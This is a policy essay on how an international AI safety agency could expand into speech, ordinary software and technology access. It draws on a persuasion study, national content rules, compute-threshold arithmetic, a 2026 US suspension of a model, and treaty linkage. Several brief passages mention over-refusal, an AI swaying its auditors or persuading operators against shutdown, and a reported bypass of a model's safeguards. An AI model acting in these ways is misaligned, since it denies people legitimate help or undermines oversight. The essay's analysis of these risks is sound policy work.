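An agency would find it harder to leave manipulation off its list if AI is good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI persuades people, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The persuader was either a human or an AI, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

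The AI moved opinions about 13 points further than the non-political chat did. None of the human groups came close:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for coaching, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

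The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when their partner was wrong.

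In the fourth experiment, an AI and 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised donations by an average of 6.6 pence per person over the comparison group, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects had faded by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the human persuaders' effect nor any effect on donations was detectable. The participants had also been paid to talk to a stranger, and few voters would spend 14 minutes talking to a campaign's chatbot.

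### Catastrophic risk or protected speech?

An official could still use these results to argue that persuasive AI is a catastrophic risk. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. One model can also hold millions of conversations at once. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that control the best models could decide which causes get this help. They also raise the possibility that an AI system with its own aims could sway its human auditors.

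The same conversations could equally be called protected speech, because they consisted mostly of arguments and factual claims about public policy. People who change their minds after hearing 37 claims are not obviously victims. A filter that blocked persuasive output would block an appeal for Save the Children as well as one for an extremist group.

The second description is more convincing for ordinary political argument. A shift in opinion about a policy is not a catastrophe, and this one mostly wore off within a year, although nobody yet knows what effect repeated conversations would have. This conclusion does not extend to an AI system that persuades its operators not to shut it down.

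Two possible compromises both have drawbacks. If the agency forbade only false claims, it would have to decide what is true about immigration or taxes. It could instead limit the length and speed of a chatbot's replies, which would remove the AI's advantage without favoring any opinion. However, limiting every conversation would make chatbots worse at explaining a tax form, and limiting only political conversations would require someone to sort conversations by subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism, Violent Extremism, and the Internet* explains that American courts are stricter with laws that regulate speech according to its topic or message, so a limit on political conversations alone would be harder to defend in the country where most of the leading companies are based.

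### An institute that gave up bias and free speech

A safety body can also move away from content. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and loss of control over AI. According to Meyer (2025), it also focused partly on social risks such as misinformation and bias. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", and that his department was handling those through other programs.

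People disagreed about how much had changed. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Fortune (2025) reported that Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute, insisted it had focused on security from the start, which would mean the government gave up little.

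Kyle also expanded the institute's work by announcing a new team on criminal misuse and including fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks the institute would cover. These are serious crimes, but not catastrophes in the sense a charter would use the word.

The institute then supported Hackenburg's persuasion experiments, which began in October 2025, and several of the researchers worked there. This didn't break Kyle's promise, because measuring how AI changes political opinions doesn't restrict anyone's speech. But the example shows that a phrase like "freedom of speech" excludes little unless the drafters say which activities they mean.

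One minister could narrow the British institute's remit with a speech and a letter, but in an international agency, members that supported the work on content might be able to block such a change.

### National rules on what AI may say

Some governments already control AI content directly. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A single clause forbids these services to generate content that promotes terrorism, incites people to subvert the state, damages the country's image, or is false and harmful. Officials can therefore use the same clause against terrorist propaganda and political criticism. The measures exempt systems not offered to the Chinese public, so they regulate what people read more than what a model can do.

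In July 2026, China added rules for AI services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to keep up an emotional relationship with the user. The rules prohibit content that encourages or glorifies suicide, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. Companies must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial authorities before launching it, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Few people would object to protecting users from a chatbot that recommends suicide, but the draft rules also barred content that endangers national security or involves illegal religious activities, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). The same safety report could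 be used to enforce both kinds of restriction.

The United States has used its buying power to influence the content AI models produce. A July 2025 White House order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that "poses an existential threat to reliable AI", and many people use the term "existential threat" for AI that escapes human control. If the government cancels a contract because a model breaks the rules, the company pays to remove it.

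This is much weaker than China's control. The order states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. Companies can also satisfy the neutrality rule by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions they give a model. Still, a company might find it cheaper to adjust one model for all its customers than to maintain a separate version for the government.

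Brookings, a research institute, contrasts the order with one by President Biden that warned of AI systems deepening discrimination. The two administrations meant nearly opposite things by "bias", so an agency that required filters against it would have had to satisfy both. The United States and China are also unlikely to agree on a list of forbidden opinions. That might keep content out of a charter altogether, or negotiators might settle on a phrase like "harmful content" that each government could interpret in its own way.

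### Two filter rules under Article 19

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. It therefore protects people who ask a chatbot questions, even if the chatbot has no rights of its own. Under human rights law, restrictions like these must pass three tests. The law must be clear enough for people to follow (legality). The restriction must be needed for one of a few aims, such as national security, public order, public health or the rights of others (necessity). It must not limit expression more than the aim justifies (proportionality).

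A narrow rule that should pass is one that forbids a model to give step-by-step help, beyond what is publicly available, in making a biological weapon that could kill more than 1,000 people. A company with a competent biologist could usually tell what this forbids, although "beyond what is publicly available" would cause some arguments. The aim is clearly legitimate, but a government would have to show that the model's help makes a difference. Researchers who work on dangerous pathogens would lose most, but the rule could reduce their loss by giving approved laboratories access to an unfiltered model.

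A broad rule might forbid models to produce content that manipulates the public or threatens social stability. This rule would probably fail on legality alone, because a call for a general strike could threaten stability and any good campaign leaflet could count as manipulation. Its necessity is also doubtful. "Social stability" resembles public order, but a government would have to identify a particular threat, and an effect on opinion that shrinks to about 2 points within a year is poor evidence of one. The rule would also restrict everyone who discusses politics with a chatbot, although a government could start with a milder measure, such as labeling political messages written by AI. Labels would tell people that AI wrote a message, though Hackenburg and colleagues note that labeling has not been found to make such messages less persuasive.

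The broad rule would be harder still to defend under American constitutional law. Citron explains that the law generally protects even calls for violence, unless the speaker intends violence that is likely and imminent.

The Covenant binds states, and China has signed but not ratified it. An AI agency would not have to meet the Article 19 test in many disputes unless its charter included the test.

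### Can a filter tell weapons from opinions?

Supporters of weapons filters can reply that the filters need not expand to cover opinions, because instructions for growing a pathogen look nothing like an argument about elections. Douek argues that child-abuse databases are accepted because the harm is grave, the category is specific, and nearly everyone agrees on both. Instructions for biological weapons come close to meeting these conditions, but political manipulation does not.

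But a hash only recognizes copies of material that somebody has already examined, while an AI filter has to judge new sentences. Even lists of examined material can lead to too much being blocked. In 2008 a British watchdog added the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions to its list of child-abuse images. Internet providers then blocked the album's Wikipedia page, and most British users could no longer edit Wikipedia at all.

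For AI models, the corresponding mistake is over-refusal, when a model turns down a harmless request. Suppose one conversation in a million seeks help with a biological weapon, and a filter catches 95 percent of these but also blocks one harmless conversation in 1,000. In a billion conversations, it would catch 950 dangerous ones and block about a million harmless ones. If the filter examined only conversations about advanced biology, and these made up one in 500, it would still catch the 950 but block only about 2,000 harmless ones. A filter for manipulation could not be limited to one subject like this, because people try to persuade each other on all kinds of subjects.

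Companies also have reason to refuse too many requests, because a regulator will punish them for failing to block a request for help with a weapon, while nobody will punish them for an unhelpful answer. They can be overcautious even without a regulator. The White House order cites a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. An agency that tests filters should therefore count wrongly refused questions as well as dangerous ones that get through.

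Engineers can, if asked, train the kind of filter used for pathogens on new examples so that it blocks opinions, though it won't start doing that by accident. The charter would have to prevent such retraining, for instance by barring the agency from requiring filters for anything except listed weapons and cyberattacks. Similarly, ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses, may not regulate content.

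## How could controls on frontier models reach ordinary software?

Controls on frontier models could reach ordinary software in two ways. An agency that had to prevent a particular capability would need to regulate smaller developers and smaller machines as that capability became cheaper to build. Or an agency could control who may use a model that companies have already built into their products, and thereby regulate those products. Agencies probably won't regulate small machines for years, and the forecasts behind that estimate are uncertain. But the United States controlled the use of a general-purpose model for 18 days in June 2026.

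### Why the threshold would have to fall

Suppose a model needs 10^25 FLOP of training, the amount at which the EU's AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities, before it can help someone design a pathogen. The agency bans training above that amount. A year later, researchers can get the same ability from a third of the computation, so a company can train the dangerous model without crossing the threshold. To keep such models banned, the agency has to lower the threshold to about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, then lower it again the following year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reaches the same conclusion. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development.

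Each cut also affects developers whose models are harmless, because FLOP measure how much computation went into training a model, not what it can do. A company that used 5×10^24 FLOP to train a model for translating contracts would come under the ban after the first cut, although its product hadn't changed.

The agency would at least have some warning before a dangerous capability spread. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that the largest developers will usually encounter such a capability first, and that efficiency gains then let more and more companies recreate it. But the number of regulated companies would therefore keep growing even if no new danger appeared.

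### How long until one processor is enough?

A fast gaming graphics card does roughly 10^14 operations a second, or about 3×10^21 FLOP in a year of continuous use. That is about 3,200 times less than 10^25. If training becomes g times more efficient every year, the gap closes after ln(3,200)/ln(g) years.

Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The table includes two values in between and shows what happens if someone links 100 such processors.

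| Efficiency gain per year | Years until one processor is enough | Years until 100 linked processors are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| 6x | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| 16x | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 60x | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The 3x rate comes from a 2024 study of language models led by Anson Ho. MIRI also uses it in the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) reports a similar estimate, that efficiency doubles every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 13 months). Closing the gap takes between 11 and 12 doublings, or about 5 years at the fast end of that interval and nearly 13 at the slow end.

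These figures don't predict when somebody will train a dangerous model at home. Nobody knows whether danger begins at 10^25 FLOP, and real training runs use chips at well below full speed. At half speed, closing the gap would take about eight months longer with a gain of 3x a year.

### Do the gains carry over to small machines?

The calculation assumes that savings measured on large training runs apply equally to small ones. They may not, because some techniques save a greater share of the work on larger runs. Memory is another obstacle. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up around a terabyte, while a gaming card holds a few dozen gigabytes. The card's owner would need a much smaller model with the same dangerous ability, and nobody has shown that such a model is possible for every dangerous ability.

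Efficient methods may also spread slowly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability, partly because companies keep their best techniques to themselves. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to growth in computation, which rose nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. But it concludes that efficiency gains do more to put existing capabilities into smaller, cheaper models than to push the frontier forward. These findings support the direction of change in the calculation but cast doubt on its speed.

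The agency's own limits might slow the trend. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to more efficient methods. But if frontier models learn to do this research, efficiency could improve much faster than it has so far.

It therefore seems doubtful that anyone could train a dangerous model on one gaming card within the next few years, but the agency would be regulating ordinary companies long before that became possible. After four years of 3x annual gains, it would have lowered the threshold to about 1.2×10^23 FLOP. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do that much training in three months. Many medium-sized companies could afford them.

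### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft shows what an agency might have to do to keep its threshold from falling. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can say in advance how much computation that would take, they chose cautious limits:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
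|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Other training with more than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed with approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

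The ban's threshold is a tenth of the AI Act's. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than existing laws do.

Scher and colleagues accept that even these limits would not hold by themselves. If efficiency kept tripling, the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink to a third of its size every year. Starting from 16 H100s, it would shrink to a single H100 in about two and a half years and to a gaming card in about four and a half. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they call doing so "certainly not morally desirable".

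The proposed treaty would instead aim to stop the efficiency gains by restricting research. Its technical body would prohibit some work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, and some work on faster AI chips. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, or allow anyone else to. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations.

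A research ban would spare the owners of small computers, but it would control scientists and what they publish instead of machines. An agency set up to inspect data centers would have to decide which computer science lectures were lawful. States that ratified a treaty containing such a ban would know what they were accepting, so this would not be drift. Under the specimen clause, however, an agency could present the same ban as one of the "measures necessary" to prevent catastrophe.

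The draft also defines AI very widely, as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or taking action. Scher and colleagues concede that this is "possibly too broad" and that it should not apply to spellcheckers or image recognition. They avoided a narrower definition because researchers might switch to a method it didn't cover. In practice, the FLOP limits would protect most ordinary software, since a spellchecker needs far less than 10^22 FLOP. The draft also protects research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, and lets the technical body make exceptions for products such as self-driving cars.

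The limits could change quickly. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately alter the FLOP thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto, so either could end an emergency expansion by withholding its approval. Other treaty members would have no veto. The Council could even amend the treaty without their ratification, and a country that joined when the limit was 16 H100s might later be held to a limit of two.

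### Rules that bind only large developers

Legislators can exempt small companies by adding a threshold for the developer's size. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A startup with $5 million in revenue will not have those duties, however cheap training becomes.

A size test works well for making rich companies behave responsibly, but not for an agency that has to "prevent" every dangerous system, because a small company or a criminal group could train one too. If the specimen clause included a size test, officials would have to leave alone a ten-person laboratory's model, even if it could help design a pathogen. They would be under great pressure to find a way around the test. States can therefore protect small developers reliably only if they accept that the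 agency won't prevent every dangerous system.

### Better defenses and rising thresholds

Defenses improve as capabilities get cheaper, but the case for lowering the threshold assumes that a capability stays just as dangerous. Suppose that a model can find a serious flaw in a hospital's software in 2026. By 2030 the supplier may have used better models to find and repair the flaw, so the old model would no longer threaten that hospital. The agency could then keep its threshold or even raise it.

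Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies favor the attacker, possibly including biological weapons. They add that even where defenders eventually win, there may be a dangerous period before the defenses are ready. This reply is strong for pathogens, since vaccines take a long time to develop and distribute. It is weaker for software, because defenders can sometimes get the best models first, though many hospitals run old equipment that nobody will ever repair.

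The charter's wording could also affect whether the threshold rises or falls. If the mandate covered only frontier models, the agency would raise its threshold as companies trained larger ones, and older models would leave its control. An agency responsible for a fixed capability has to lower its threshold instead. The specimen clause refers to systems that "pose catastrophic risks" rather than to frontier models, so it would push the threshold down.

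The effect of a low threshold also depends on what happens when a developer crosses it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes thresholds as an "initial filter" for finding models that may be dangerous. If crossing a low threshold led only to a short test, a small company would spend some time and money on it, but under MIRI's draft, a company that crossed the upper threshold would lose its model.

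### How a control on spyware caught security researchers

Governments have already tried to restrict a dangerous kind of software, and the restrictions also affected people who defend against it. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2013) that agree on lists of weapons and civilian goods with military uses. Each member controls exports of the listed items under its own laws. In December 2013, the members added tools for "intrusion software" to the lists after reports that companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

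The members defined intrusion software, roughly, as software designed to evade monitoring or defeat a device's protections so that it can take or change data or make a program follow outside instructions. They controlled the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

Security researchers also need that technology. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes code that exploits it, then sends the code and an explanation to the company that made the software. If the company was in another country, she might have needed an export license to warn it.

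In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the control. Security companies and researchers objected so strongly that the government never put those rules into force and asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a flaw or respond to a cyberattack.

The members did not want to hinder security research, but they still took four years to fix the problem. They had described the software by what it does, and defenders need to do many of the same things as attackers. An AI agency that banned models able to find flaws in software would also ban models that help repair them. The members did eventually correct their mistake, probably because it affected large companies that governments listened to. Governments might be less likely to listen to a hospital or small software company caught by an AI rule.

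### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The overlap between attack and defense also led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model made by Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version of the same model with some safeguards removed for approved cybersecurity work. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

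In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models could do the same, and that applying the government's standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger, but it also said the government's letter gave no details of the concern, which made the order hard to assess.

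The order cited a rule about military intelligence in telling Anthropic it needed an export license, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. The essay calls this choice odd and questions whether the company had exported anything. The government expanded its control by interpreting a rule about foreign military intelligence to cover a product that, according to Anthropic, served hundreds of millions of people.

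The order also affected software that used the model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The article warns companies to check internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems that sent data to the model automatically. If a foreign employee could use such a tool, the company might be breaking the rules, even if the employee had never logged in to Claude. A hospital's scheduling tool could come under a security control in the same way if it sent data to a restricted model.

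On 26 June the government began restoring access for selected users. Wingrove and Metz, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model gets approval from Trump admin*, report that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but did not mention Fable 5. So the version with fewer safeguards returned first. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, report that more than 100 American institutions could use it, including major companies and government agencies. There was a good argument for starting with organizations that defend critical infrastructure, but Nordqvist (2026), in *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model*, notes that the government did not publicly explain how it chose them.

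That day, at the government's request but without a comparable order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and gave the authorities the partners' details, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

The government lifted the controls on both of Anthropic's models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Lutnick said in a post that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Republic World, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). The word "approve" suggests a licensing system. Anthropic had said it would support letting the government block unsafe releases under a statute that set out a fair and transparent process, but that the order imposing the controls did not meet that standard.

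The suspension is good evidence that officials with security powers can end up deciding who may use a general-purpose model, although it was short and came from one government with a specific worry about cyberattacks. An international agency with power over "use" could make such decisions for every member country. Those decisions might be harder to reverse, because the agency might need rival governments to agree, whereas a single department lifted the American controls. If the agency kept a list of approved users, every member would want its own hospitals, banks and power companies on it.

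## Why do treaty negotiations add subjects to a narrow mandate?

A state that would lose from a narrow treaty can refuse to join, and a concession on another subject is often the easiest way to persuade it. States ratify the added subject, so it is not drift, but it gives the new organization a second task that can then expand independently. For an AI agency, that task would most likely be providing access to technology, which would require the agency to decide who gets access and how much.

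### A package that two states will accept

Suppose a treaty would limit dangerous training runs. State A fears a catastrophe and would gain 6 units from the limit. State B cares less about the danger and would have to admit inspectors, so it would lose 2. A second treaty would give B access to A's technology, so B would gain 5 and A would lose 3. Either treaty alone would fail because one state would veto it, but each state would gain 3 if negotiators combined them.

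| State | Safety limit | Technology access | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | −3 | +3 |
| B | −2 | +5 | +3 |

In a 1979 article on issue linkage, the economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett argued that such packages can benefit everyone when one subject favors one side and another subject favors the other. Other writers had mostly treated linkage as pressure, in which a strong state uses its power over one subject to extract concessions on another. Instead of linking subjects, A could pay B 4 units to accept the safety limit, and each would gain 2. But governments find it hard to justify paying a foreign state to sign a treaty, so they trade concessions.

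In this example the access scheme is worth having, because B gains more than A loses. But linkage can also get a wasteful scheme adopted. If access were worth only 2.5 to B and A still lost 3 by granting it, the package would leave A with a net gain of 3 and B with 0.5, so both would sign. Yet A could instead keep its technology and pay B 3 units, which would leave A just as well off and B better off.

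Adding a subject can also destroy an agreement. James Sebenius, who had worked on the American delegation to the law of the sea talks, made this point in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983). For example, a state C that makes AI chips might gain 1 from the safety limit but lose 2 from the access scheme, which forces it to sell some chips cheaply. C would have signed a treaty with only the safety limit, but it will reject the package because the access scheme, which was added to bring in B, leaves C worse off than having no treaty.

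In 1980 the political scientist Ernst Haas described three ways that states link subjects in negotiations. Some links are tactical, meaning that negotiators trade one subject for an unrelated one. Others are substantive, because shared knowledge has persuaded states that they can't manage one subject without the other. In fragmented linkage, a coalition supports a package although its members are unsure how the parts connect. Safety and access to computing power could form a substantive link, since an agency that tracks AI chips to find dangerous training runs also learns which countries have very few chips. Officials would then have a sincere argument for handling safety and access together, and the two would be harder to separate later.

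The original bargain may not last either. If the agency doubled its access program, and the program's benefits and burdens doubled too, A's burden would rise to 6, canceling its gain from the safety limit. B's total gain would rise to 8. B would therefore still favor expansion after A had stopped benefiting, and if cuts required unanimity, B could block them.

### Patents and seabed minerals

The WTO has rules on patents and copyright because of a bargain of this kind. Before the WTO opened in 1995, a separate UN agency, the World Intellectual Property Organization, administered most treaties on the subject and had little means of enforcing them. The United States, Europe and Japan wanted stronger rules in a body that could authorize trade sanctions. Many developing countries, led by India and Brazil, resisted but eventually accepted the rules in a package that also included promises to phase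 out import quotas on clothing and open up trade in farm goods. American threats of unilateral sanctions helped persuade them. States had to accept almost the whole package or stay out of the new organization.

Intellectual property has remained part of the WTO, though members have loosened some of the rules, mainly for medicines. In 2003 they let countries export generic drugs made under compulsory license to countries that could not make their own, and in 2022 they relaxed some patent rules for COVID-19 vaccines. The poorest members still have exemptions. But the United States and Europe have obtained stricter rules in separate trade agreements.

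The poorest countries also got a promise of technology transfer, but it was much weaker than the patent rules. Rich members must give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, but the agreement doesn't specify how much or what kind. In 2008, the researcher Suerie Moon reviewed governments' reports on this duty and found that many of the programs they listed did not target the poorest countries or did not transfer technology.

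The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea went much further for developing countries. Naval powers wanted secure passage through straits, coastal states wanted control of the waters near their shores, and developing countries wanted a share of deep-seabed minerals. The package therefore included an international authority with its own mining company. Private miners would have had to sell that company their technology on request, and the authority would have limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

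The United States refused to sign, largely because of these provisions, and most other industrial countries stayed out. In 1994, before the Convention entered into force, negotiators revised the provisions. They dropped compulsory technology transfer and the production limits, and required the authority's company to begin operating through joint ventures. Most industrial countries then joined, although the United States still has not ratified the Convention.

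In both cases the outcome favored states with technology to protect. The link between intellectual property and clothing quotas survived because powerful members wanted it, even though the subjects had little to do with each other and Haas's distinction would suggest a fragile link. Two cases can't establish a rule, but these fit Liu's evidence that organizations expand where their most powerful member is interested. An AI agency's access program would probably be safest from cuts if the leading AI countries also gained from it, for instance by selling the chips.

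### The resolution on access and monopoly

Developing countries have made access one of their conditions for supporting AI governance. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, when the General Assembly created the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue in August 2025. It warned that the group's "considerable flexibility" in the talks did not mean it had given up its core priorities, including help with building capacity, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

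Russia took up the same cause in November 2026 with a draft resolution in the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Its official purpose was to support the Panel and the Dialogue after their first year, but according to RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, its 13 paragraphs also covered technology transfer, digital sovereignty, and cultural and linguistic diversity. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, adds that the draft opposes the monopolization of AI by a small group of countries and corporations and calls for wider access for developing nations. The draft excludes military uses.

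The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian accounts give 42 abstentions. The Russian state agency TASS reported that Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted in favor. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

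Opponents mostly criticized the draft's procedure and wording. The United States said the draft favored particular technologies and approaches, and the United Kingdom said it lacked consensus. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before states had discussed the substance. Ireland probably meant the coming review of the Global Digital Compact, which states had already argued about in 2025. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reports that an earlier draft of the resolution on the Panel and Dialogue would have had governments negotiate a declaration for the review, but the final text provided only for consultations.

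Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, called the objections pretexts and said Western states really opposed technology sharing and development assistance. He also said Russia had removed the most contentious passages after others accused it of creating parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the Dialogue's summary and paying too much attention to open-source technology.

Chumakov's explanation is hard to reconcile with a Chinese resolution that the Assembly adopted in July 2024, which urged countries to help developing states gain access to AI. According to Vedomosti, 140 countries supported it, and Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reports that the United States was among them. The American government has since changed, which may explain its vote in 2026. European governments, though, had accepted access as a subject, so they more likely voted no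 because of their complaints about procedure or their distrust of Russia.

The support was also narrower than Russia suggested. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so at least 50 of them did not vote for a text written largely around their demands. Zambia abstained because developing countries lacked secured resources to take part properly in the next Dialogue. Mexico voted in favor but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Mexico had good reason to ask, because within about a year of the scientific panel's creation, states were using a resolution meant to support it to pursue technology transfer.

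### Who would get the chips, the models and the money?

Governments can agree that everyone should benefit from AI without deciding what an agency would have to do about it. The main options would give the agency quite different powers.

Compute quotas would give the agency the most control, because it would set each country's share of AI chips. Any formula would be contentious. Suppose the agency had 100,000 chips for two countries, one with 80 percent of their combined population and the other with 75 percent of their combined electricity. The first country would get 80,000 chips if the agency divided them by population, but 25,000 if it divided them by electricity. The shared regional pools of processors proposed at the Barbados summit stop short of national quotas, but whoever ran a pool would still need a rule for rationing it.

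The United States has already come close to setting quotas for security reasons. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, generally at the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s each through 2027, with exceptions. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Under that rule, officials who wanted to keep chips away from China would also have decided how much computing power countries such as India and Poland could import.

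Licenses would give countries the right to use a model rather than the hardware to build one. Ho and colleagues suggested a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or acquire advanced models and distribute them to underserved countries. It would have to choose the recipients and set the conditions of use. In its "Xiong'an Vision" of October 2026, China called for more open-source cooperation to give developing nations fair access to frontier AI, according to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026). Nobody has to choose who receives an open-source model, because anyone can download it. But a safety agency would find this kind of sharing the hardest to accept, since users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

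A fund would let the agency distribute money or services. The UN's High-level Advisory Body recommended an independently governed global fund for AI, which would pay for resources such as shared computing, data and testing tools in countries that lacked them. The Windfall Clause (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) would have AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. An agency that collected those payments would decide how to divide income from AI, which is a very different task from inspecting data centers.

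Many developing countries ask for technology transfer, and the Russian draft includes it. The term could mean training engineers or handing over trade secrets. Training would need little more than a budget. If companies had to hand over trade secrets, the agency would have to decide what they must disclose and at what price, as the seabed authority would have done under the 1982 rules.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) combines sharing with safety. States would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe systems, and coordinate so that outsiders could not undercut them. A country that refused inspectors might then lose its supply of chips, so the agency could enforce its rules without sanctions or force. But this would also make its safety judgments suspect, because finding a country's laboratory unsafe would free up chips for others.

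The two jobs would also conflict inside the agency, because staff who distribute models succeed when many people use them, while staff who prevent misuse may want fewer copies. The access program would have more grateful clients and more visible results, so a director who needed votes for the next budget would be tempted to favor it.

### Could a separate fund buy the same consent?

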